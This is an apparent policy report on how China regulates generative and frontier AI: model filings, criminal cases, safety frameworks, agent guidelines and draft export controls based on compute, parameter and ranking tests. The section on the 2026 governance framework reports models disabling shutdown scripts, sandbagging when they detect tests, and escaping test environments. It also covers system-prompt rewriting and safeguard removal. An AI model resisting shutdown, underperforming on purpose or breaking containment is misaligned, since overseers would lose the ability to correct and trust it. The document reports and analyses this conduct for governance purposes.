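Tests for these dangers also differ from the Chinese standard's, in which a grader checks whether an answer contains forbidden content. To judge whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, testers need specialists who can tell whether its instructions would work and whether they add anything to what is in a textbook. For cyberattacks, testers usually give the model tools and a practice network and see how far it gets. The attacks the standard covers are those on the model itself, such as hidden instructions in its input, data theft and backdoors planted during training.

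The standard's tests provide the least information about loss of control. They rely on single answers to single questions, which reveal little about how a model behaves when it works alone for hours or whether it acts differently when it detects a test. The standard also sets no limit on model size or training compute.

The CAC doesn't publish the questions it asks in its own tests, so they may cover more than this. But all the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise expected content to be the main concern.

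### More than a thousand filings

The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, a year after the measures took effect. By 30 June 2026 it had accepted 988 services and registered another 598 applications, the business news outlet Yicai reported in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Four months later, the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gave totals of 1,245 services and 955 applications.

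| End of | Services filed, total | New filings | Applications registered, total | New registrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 748 | 446 (full year) | 435 | 330 (full year) |
| February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 | 46 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 530 | 49 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

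The 2025 totals are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its May update give the additions for the first four months of 2026. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) covers July and August.

The CAC accepted about 66 services a month in September and October 2026, up from an average of about 16 a month in the first year. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the full review for high-risk models. The counts don't show whether the agency has since hired more reviewers or now spends less time on each model.

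These totals are a poor measure of how much advanced AI China has. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the deep-synthesis and generative records in April 2025 and counted 3,739 tools, including product-picture generators and customer-service voices. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three. Filers described 971 of the tools as "large models", but Trivium's analyst suspects that most of these were lightly adjusted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama.

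The list is also a poor guide to what a filed model can do now, because new versions seldom appear in it. Qian found that the list records model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry. The Interim Measures provide for changes to a filing, but the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records only one change, when the list held more than 1,200 services. Under the national standard, a company must organise a new in-house safety assessment after an important update and keep the records, but the standard does not define how large an update has to be to count as important.

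Officials may know about upgrades that the public list leaves out. Bit Wise cites accounts of regular contact between the CAC and companies after launch, much like the agency's dealings with social media platforms. But a foreign government could not tell from the list whether an entry from 2023 now refers to a model many times more capable.

### Enforcement

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own, but Article 21 refers to the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and other laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning and order the provider to correct it, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Suspension is the heavier threat because a company with millions of users would hardly notice a fine of 100,000 yuan but could lose those users to a competitor during a month offline.

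Much of the CAC's visible activity in 2026 concerned labels on AI-generated content. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, explained in an article that China's labelling rules and mandatory technical standard are meant to show what AI produced and where it came from (summarised in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). In February the agency cracked down on false information spread without an AI label, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). This kind of enforcement deals with material already in circulation, so officials don't need to know how a model was trained.

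The heaviest punishments have come from criminal courts. Alien Chat was an app that let users talk with AI companions. In 2023 its developers, identified in the judgment as Liu and Chen, connected it to a foreign language model and rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to make it produce sexual content. They launched the app in June, two months before the Interim Measures took effect. By the time of the investigation, it had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had taken in 3.63 million yuan (about US$510,000).

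Police sampled 12,495 stretches of conversation from 150 paying users and classed 3,618, or 29 percent, as obscene. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced one of the two developers to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit. They appealed. On 3 December 2026 a higher court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material but left the sentences unchanged, according to the newspaper Yangtse Evening Post in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The app can no longer be downloaded.

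A second case ended similarly, though it involved much less money. Six people led by a former programmer at a large games company broke the safety limits on a base model and sold sexual chats and images. They launched on an overseas platform in January 2025 and earned about US$24,000 before police arrested them that September. A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, sentenced them to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, as Legal Daily reported in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

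The defendants in Yuyao pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a system the developers had built, so the developers had substantial control over the output. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, distinguished the defendants from the maker of the underlying model, since such a model normally has safety filters and is not in itself a criminal tool. By that reasoning, a company that releases an open-weight model with working safeguards would probably not be liable if someone else removes them.

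Both prosecutions show that Chinese courts will imprison AI developers, even over a service launched on a foreign platform. But in each case prosecutors charged an old offence, obscenity for profit, and relied on chats and images that police could sample and count. If a company trained a model larger than an agreement allows, police would have no comparable evidence readily available, and prosecutors would need an offence that covers it.

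### Is it a licence?

The Chinese word for this procedure, *bei'an*, suggests that a company only informs the regulator. Two scholars quoted by Bit Wise disagree about whether that is still accurate. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something close to licensing by refusing to accept a registration until the model satisfied them. MERICS describes the system in a similar way. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies needed no licence before launch and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices.

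Some of the disagreement may come from looking at different companies. A business that builds an application on a filed model only registers locally, while the model's developer goes through the longer review. For developers, the evidence favours Sheehan. Officials see and test the model before launch, and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. A company that launched anyway would be breaking the rules, so the filing is in practice a licence.

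The law is less clear about whether filing is a permit. The Interim Measures never call it one, and Article 23 mentions permits separately, as something a provider needs where another law requires one. In a 2025 article, Liu Tianlong, a law student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, finds the legal nature of algorithm filing disputed and its scope unclear. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a Chinese legal study, recommends requiring filing offices to accept applications and tell companies what to correct, and settling the standards for reviewing different classes of algorithm. An applicant who never receives a refusal also has little to appeal against. This vagueness gives officials flexibility, but it would make a poor basis for an international promise, because other governments could not point to a rule that obliges the CAC to refuse a filing.

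Local governments want more filings. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for getting models filed from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million in 2025. Qian reports that dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filed model. The largest of these rewards is fifty times the top fine for not filing an algorithm. The Beijing Municipal Government advertises the city's share of the list, more than 200 models and 30 percent of the national total, in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline the filing of large models and reduce its cost to companies.

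So the filing is a licence, but one that officials at several levels would like companies to get, because the CAC controls content and has no reason to limit the number or power of the models that meet its requirements. Under a chemical quota, giving more to one producer leaves less for the others, but the AI system doesn't make officials choose between applicants. A provincial office that turned away a strong local developer would also be working against the city that had offered to pay for the developer's success.

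The CAC can add requirements quickly when its leaders have a new concern. In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan wrote in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that draft rules for "anthropomorphic AI", chatbots that imitate human companions, could place a heavy burden on the chatbots' makers. By the end of October the CAC was already counting such services separately and had accepted one in the latest two months. It also identified three services that run on users' phones. A category for unusually capable models would be no harder to add, but reviewers would need tests that the present standard lacks, and developers would still file after training their models.

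## Chinese safety rules for frontier models

Since 2024, Chinese officials have warned that advanced AI could help people make weapons or could escape human control. Most of these warnings are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that a national standards committee has revised every September and that companies have no legal duty to follow. To enforce an international limit, officials would need a binding rule that lets them stop a model that fails a test for one of these dangers.

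### Three versions of the Governance Framework

The committee is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, which also drafted the content test for the CAC's filings. The series began with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The CAC guides the work, and its data and technology centre helped write the third version, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI safety through a committee with strong technical expertise.

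The warnings about loss of control have become more concrete each year. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for power. In 2025 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The committee also adopted a new principle, "preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

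Both of those versions described a possible future, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, as models learn to optimise and improve themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of this trend will exceed what people can foresee and control.

The third version also lists behaviour that developers and testers have already reported. Some models changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Some broke out of their test environment and into real computer systems to raise their test scores. The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around the barriers of a test environment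 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

TC260 notes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. This is a serious problem for any permit that depends on a test before launch, because a model that hides its abilities could pass the test and use them later.

The committee has also changed how it treats misuse. The 2024 version already covered the danger that AI would make biological and chemical weapons easier to build. The 2026 version has a separate heading for cyberattacks. It describes attackers who direct complex operations in ordinary language, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that begin an attack while pursuing a legitimate goal.

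Open-weight models are awkward for Chinese officials because the country's best-known developers release them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the 2025 framework as evidence of growing concern about the abuse of such models, but describes its countermeasures as weak. The 2026 version explains the problem more clearly. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy that people have downloaded. The committee also criticises closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing them. A state television interviewer says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the new version draws red lines on how people download and use open models. Those lines seem to bind users more than the companies that decide whether to release the weights.

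The committee's list of AI safety risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. Officials who regard chip controls as a safety risk might object to an international cap on training compute for the same reason.

### A yardstick for regulators

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it when they supervise companies. Developers therefore have some reason to read it, but a regulator who wanted to punish a company would still have to cite a violation of another rule.

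The framework would be hard to enforce as written. It grades risks by factors such as where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. An inspector would need numbers, or at least a test, for each factor before using it to refuse a permit.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the third version, said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data centre, acknowledged in the same article that China still lacked regular expert testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. These tasks are simpler than detecting a model that deceives its testers.

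### What Chinese companies have promised

In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signers promised to define the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

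Zhipu missed that deadline. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. The institute cautioned that it scored companies partly on self-governance and disclosure, which are less customary in Chinese business. The grade is therefore better evidence of what the companies had published than of what they did internally, but published evidence matters most to a foreign government trying to check a promise.

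China's AI Industry Alliance organised a separate set of pledges in December 2024. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their work. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety, covered these commitments alongside plans to include frontier risks in technical standards. The pledges are voluntary, and companies do not lose any permits for breaking them.

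Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the central role of CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), in company commitments, safety evaluations and standards. The same people could therefore turn a company commitment into a safety test and later into a standard.

Some developers have recently gone further on their own. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for September and October 2026 include a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi. Concordia AI also tests frontier models independently. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold. Voluntary work seems to be making the most progress on dangers that a company can reduce by having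 its models refuse requests.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

In July 2026 a research centre led by MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate for safety governance (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

The benchmark will score six qualities: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Under human supervision, software will test models with many unusual inputs and attempts to bypass their safeguards. This is more demanding than a fixed list of questions, and it could produce the comparable numbers that the Governance Framework lacks.

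But the centre plans to cover 31 risks in five groups, the same numbers as in the CAC's content standard, so it has probably adopted that standard's list. The list does not explicitly include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. "Value alignment" could cover a model that resists its operators, but in Chinese standards the phrase may equally refer to political and social values. The project's stated purpose is to help companies comply with rules, and MIIT has not announced a minimum score that models must reach before release.

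In August 2026 a vice-minister said that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Their relevance to an international limit depends on whether any of them measures a severe risk and whether companies must pass it.

### Rules for AI agents

The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover afterwards. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities.

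These guidelines come closest to imposing a duty on loss of control. They concern agents that misbehave while carrying out tasks, for example by deleting a customer's files, and not models that copy themselves to escape their developer. But a company that can cut off an agent's access and restore what it changed is better prepared for both problems.

Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 90-page report in which TC260 identified 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. Most are practical problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The proposed remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The 2026 Governance Framework also has an annex on managing agents.

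An official could test an agent that books and pays for travel by asking the company to stop it halfway through a payment and show what it had done. A successful test would show only that the stop control worked that day, on that version, with an agent that did not resist. As with the incinerators that destroy HFC-23, safety depends on how the company runs the system every day, so officials would have to follow a check before launch with monitoring. As far as published accounts show, neither the guidelines nor the committee's report gives officials automatic access to a company's logs.

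### How a recommended standard becomes binding

Ng's *AI Policy in China* arranges the country's AI policy in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Companies normally have to meet only the standards that China marks as mandatory. But a recommended standard becomes compulsory in practice, without any change to its text, if a regulator won't issue a permit to companies that don't meet it.

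The content test for chatbots followed this route:

1. The Interim Measures of 2023 required a security assessment but set no pass mark.
2. In February 2024 TC260 issued a technical document with question banks and pass marks. It told companies to assess their models against the document and submit the results when they filed.
3. CAC offices made the self-assessment part of the filing dossier.
4. TC260 developed the document into the recommended national standard now in force.

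The CAC can enforce the standard even though the standard hasn't been declared mandatory. It can withhold the filing from a model that fails, and the developer can't legally offer the model to the public without a filing. The CAC has also used a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content.

This has not happened for any frontier risk in the published rules. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it attached no questions or pass marks to these dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final national standards on AI security, released in 2025, still concentrated on current harms rather than frontier risks.

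The CAC could probably add such a test for public models without a new law. TC260 would write a procedure to measure, for example, how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, and the CAC would ask developers of large models to include the result in every dossier. The first content test came about six months after the Interim Measures. A weapons test would be harder to design, but the administrative steps would be the same.

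Models used only inside a company are exempt from filing, so a standard enforced through filing could not stop a dangerous training run. Officials would need new authority to regulate development, and in November 2026 the government announced that it was preparing rules to do so.

### The plans announced in November 2026

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, described safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to deployment. It also plans laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and rules for important uses of AI. These details come from AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of news reports. The rules would probably apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, among other companies.

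A law on computing power could give officials their first legal basis for limiting training compute. It could instead, for example, regulate how data centres share capacity or direct more capacity to favoured companies. The commission, which is responsible for economic growth, has its own reasons to want more computing power. A summary that gives only the law's subject isn't enough to tell which of these the law would do.

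The commission promised to review the standards regularly and update provisions that no longer fit. It gave no timetable, and no official draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

On 24 November, the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China and several other countries had drawn up a guideline on the risks of generative AI, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The agency called it the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Its examples were deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. Such a standard could give countries common methods, but these examples are again mostly current harms.

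Progress on a general AI law has been slower. In 2025 Concordia AI saw no rush to pass one. That year's revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new duties for companies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Legal experts have since circulated their own draft AI laws, which have no legal force but show what the government might consider.

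### Groundwork for binding limits, or a substitute for them

This record can be read as a sign that officials are preparing binding limits. They have named the dangers more precisely each year and assigned TC260 to put them into technical language. China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", which makes it politically safer for ministries to act. In the 2026 framework, the committee also called for research into shared rules against catastrophic risks. The content filing developed similarly, with officials testing models before the procedure appeared in any published rule.

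The ozone case offers some support, because China issued weak circulars on CFCs before it adopted a quota that worked. But treaty deadlines and foreign money drove that change, and nothing comparable is pushing the AI standards forward.

The other reading is that China's development goals will keep the rules soft. TC260 states in the 2026 framework that promoting innovation and development is the first priority. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which makes strict limits seem less urgent. When the head of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). The rewards that local governments pay for filed models add to the pressure to keep the rules soft.

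That rejection is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government can refuse an American company's plan and still regulate its own developers. The missing tests are stronger evidence. TC260 wrote detailed pass marks for political content within months, but after three versions of the framework it has published none for weapons or loss of control. This is partly because testers in every country struggle to measure whether a model would escape control. That explanation is less convincing for cyberattacks, because testers can already use practice networks to measure how well a model carries them out.

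An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind". This view fits the evidence best, because the rules now in force are lenient on frontier risks and the November plans are too vague to show that this will change. A compulsory cyberattack test in the CAC's filing dossier, or a compute threshold in a draft standard, would be much stronger evidence of a decision than a fourth version of the framework.

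## Export licensing of large models since October 2026

One Chinese draft rule contains a compute threshold, but in a list of controlled exports rather than a safety standard. In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, MOFCOM (商务部) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controlling exports of 23 AI technologies, including the largest models. The licensing requirement is still a draft. For now, companies have a lighter duty, in effect since 16 October, to register any export of a listed technology with MOFCOM beforehand.

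### The draft list and the duty already in force

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue that divides technologies into three classes, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. They may export anything else without a licence but must register the contract. Any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or cooperation is an export, so selling a company can count as well as selling a patent.

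The October draft would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, prohibiting 14 and restricting 26. The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted the list by early December. The previous revision took just over six months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 to adoption on 15 July. At that pace, the ministries would adopt the October draft in late April 2027.

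The registration duty fills the gap until then. (Registration here always means reporting an export to MOFCOM.) It also covers exports that companies had begun but not finished by 16 October. A company must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership of it to someone abroad
- licenses it for use abroad
- lets a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of the business that holds it
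- exports it in some other way that MOFCOM has said requires registration.

Exporters state on the form who is exporting the technology, who will receive it and in which country, what it is for and how much they expect to be paid. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement includes no grounds for refusing a registration and no penalty for failing to register, so any punishment would have to come under the trade laws it is based on. In written answers to reporters, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the purpose was to learn what companies want to export and to guard against possible risks.

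### Where the draft came from

The rule on foreign control looks like a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent drew wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for US$2–2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. They prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said that it was independent again. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the magazine Nanfengchuang (南风窗), says the case played an important part in making China's AI export controls a standing system. Under the new duty, MOFCOM would learn of such a sale before it happened.

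Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a state-media commentary account. They consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading AI companies. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two Beijing lawyers who took part in the discussions, said that officials repeatedly adjusted some of the technical limits over the following months to keep up with the industry. The lawyers also thought the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

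The companies had good reason to take part, because small changes in a threshold affect who needs a licence. Their involvement probably made the limits more realistic, and may also partly explain why the limits interfere so little with the companies' current business.

### Three tests for a large model

Nanfengchuang summarises the technical annex to the announcement. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

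1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its abilities rank in the global top ten.

Separate rules apply to models of any size, depending on their training data. A developer would need a licence to export a model trained on "important data", and could not export one trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law.

The parameter test is the easiest to check, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the limit of 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is under the limit, with 1.6 trillion, but Nanfengchuang places it in the world's top ten, which would be enough to restrict it.

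The ranking test needs no updating, because it compares models with their current competitors. But someone has to choose the ranking, and different benchmarks put models in different orders. A model can also drop out of the top ten just because competitors have released better ones. This suits a government that wants to protect a technological lead, and MOFCOM says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. The test would work badly as a safety limit, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid remains just as dangerous when ten newer models can do it better.

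Separate tests apply to AI agents. A planning technology would be restricted if it could break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80 percent accuracy in dividing the work and 90 percent success on individual steps. Other limits apply to systems that coordinate 60 or more agents at once, or that choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools.

These numbers are much more precise than anything in the Governance Framework, and an official could test an agent against them. But they measure how useful an agent is rather than how dangerous it is, and the planning threshold is fairly low. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time and one failure ruins the job, the agent finishes only about 12 percent of its jobs (0.9^20).

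### Working out the compute

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

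Only active parameters count, meaning those the model uses to process a given token. In many recent models, called sparse models, these are a small part of the total because each token passes through only a few of the many smaller networks that make up the model. In a dense model, every token uses every parameter.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 billion of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token and that Moonshot trained the model on 40 trillion tokens. Then:

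6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, although the model is 40 percent over the parameter threshold. If trained on the same number of tokens, Kimi K3 would reach 10^26 operations only if about 417 billion parameters, or 15 percent of the total, were active. The table compares Kimi K3 with two hypothetical dense models, also trained on 40 trillion tokens.

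| Illustrative model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Compute | At least 10^26? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, the size of Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Dense, the same size | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 6.7 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Dense, smaller | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

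All three models would be restricted, because meeting any one of the tests is enough. The compute test alone would not cover the sparse model, and the parameter test alone would not cover the small dense one. A developer could still design a model to stay just under both limits, and only the ranking test could cover such a model.

### Why 10^26 operations may be too high

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If compute were the only test, a Chinese company with the same 2026 models could have exported most of them without a licence.

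The same is probably true of many Chinese models, which trail the frontier by some months and are often sparse. Most models covered by the Chinese draft would then fall under it because of the parameter and ranking tests. A treaty that relied only on a threshold of 10^26 operations could leave out some of the world's most capable models from the day it took effect.

Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year.

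Officials could lower the threshold each year to compensate, much as the environment ministry lowers chemical quotas. But each cut would extend licensing to companies with smaller budgets and give regulators more companies to watch, as with the foam makers in the CFC-11 case.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking a compute limit. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders have to guess the number of training tokens, and often the number of active parameters too. If a foreign government similarly overestimated a Chinese developer's compute, it could accuse the developer of exceeding a limit it had kept to.

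A compute limit also needs counting rules. Suppose one company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and another company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company reached the threshold on its own. The formula also leaves out some compute, such as that used in reinforcement learning to generate many trial answers, so that the model can learn from the ones that score well.

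Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on the total computing power a company uses in a year could slow its research even if every training run stayed under 10^26 operations.

### Selling answers without selling the model

MOFCOM counts a transaction as an export if restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreign customer uses a model through an API (a connection that lets one program call another over the internet), the customer sends a question to the developer's server and gets an answer back, but the parameters stay on the server. MOFCOM therefore doesn't count API access as exporting the model, and it treats apps, websites and online software the same way.

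Installing the model on a computer abroad counts as an export because the parameters leave the developer's possession, or at least the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported the same distinction between overseas deployment and API access. The table shows how the draft would treat a model that met one of the three tests.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
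| --- | --- |
| API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model |
| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the catalogue |
| A new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| A copy on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| A copy on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs an ordinary licence |

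The exemption for light versions doesn't quite fit the ministry's test, since some parameters end up on a foreign phone or laptop. MOFCOM may regard such small models as harmless, or may not want to obstruct sales of Chinese devices.

Controlling copies of a model makes sense if the aim is to keep technology from competitors. It does much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal can get help with a cyberattack through an API, without having a copy. The developer can at least monitor its API and block abusive customers, which it can't do when someone runs a copy on their own machine.

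The United States briefly went further. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models, or transferring them to any foreign person, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order, which also covered access to the models, had been withdrawn by 6 July, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce development centre. It applied to named models from one company, whereas China's draft would apply to any developer whose model met the tests. That makes the Chinese approach closer to what a treaty would need, since every company could work out in advance whether the rules applied to it.

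### Open weights

The draft makes publishing a model's weights easier than installing a copy for a single foreign customer, even though publishing makes the whole model available to anyone abroad. Models already released are outside the catalogue, and new releases would get an automatic licence, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). MOFCOM's spokesperson said that with such a licence a company could in practice export as soon as it had reported.

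Once a model's weights are public, they permanently fall outside the catalogue. A company could therefore end controls on a restricted model by reporting one release. Of the four large models that Nanfengchuang discusses, only the closed ERNIE 5.0 seems likely to face a real restriction. Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers, but could still sell access to it through an API.

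This arrangement makes sense for a country that wants foreign developers to build on its models. MOFCOM says it wants to support open-source innovation, and open models have given Chinese companies much of their influence abroad. But the arrangement would be backwards for an international agreement meant to stop dangerous models from spreading, because a licensed customer can be made to delete its copy, at least in principle, while nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

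Under the automatic licence, companies would already have to contact officials before each release, and officials would have a record of it. The government could make the licence depend on a safety test by revising the catalogue, without creating a new system. MOFCOM would need another agency's help with the test, because a trade ministry has little experience of judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

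DeepSeek considered a condition of this kind for itself. The company published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026 and had removed it from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Under the policy, staff would test every model meant for open release without the safeguards that protect DeepSeek's own online service. The tests would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that matched or exceeded the leading reference models in any of these areas would stay closed unless further analysis found a sufficient safety margin.

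DeepSeek decides how much analysis a model needs by comparing it with other companies' models, so its levels move with the frontier, much as MOFCOM's ranking does. But the analysis is meant to measure danger. The policy is voluntary, and the withdrawal makes it unclear whether DeepSeek will follow it.

### The first two registrations

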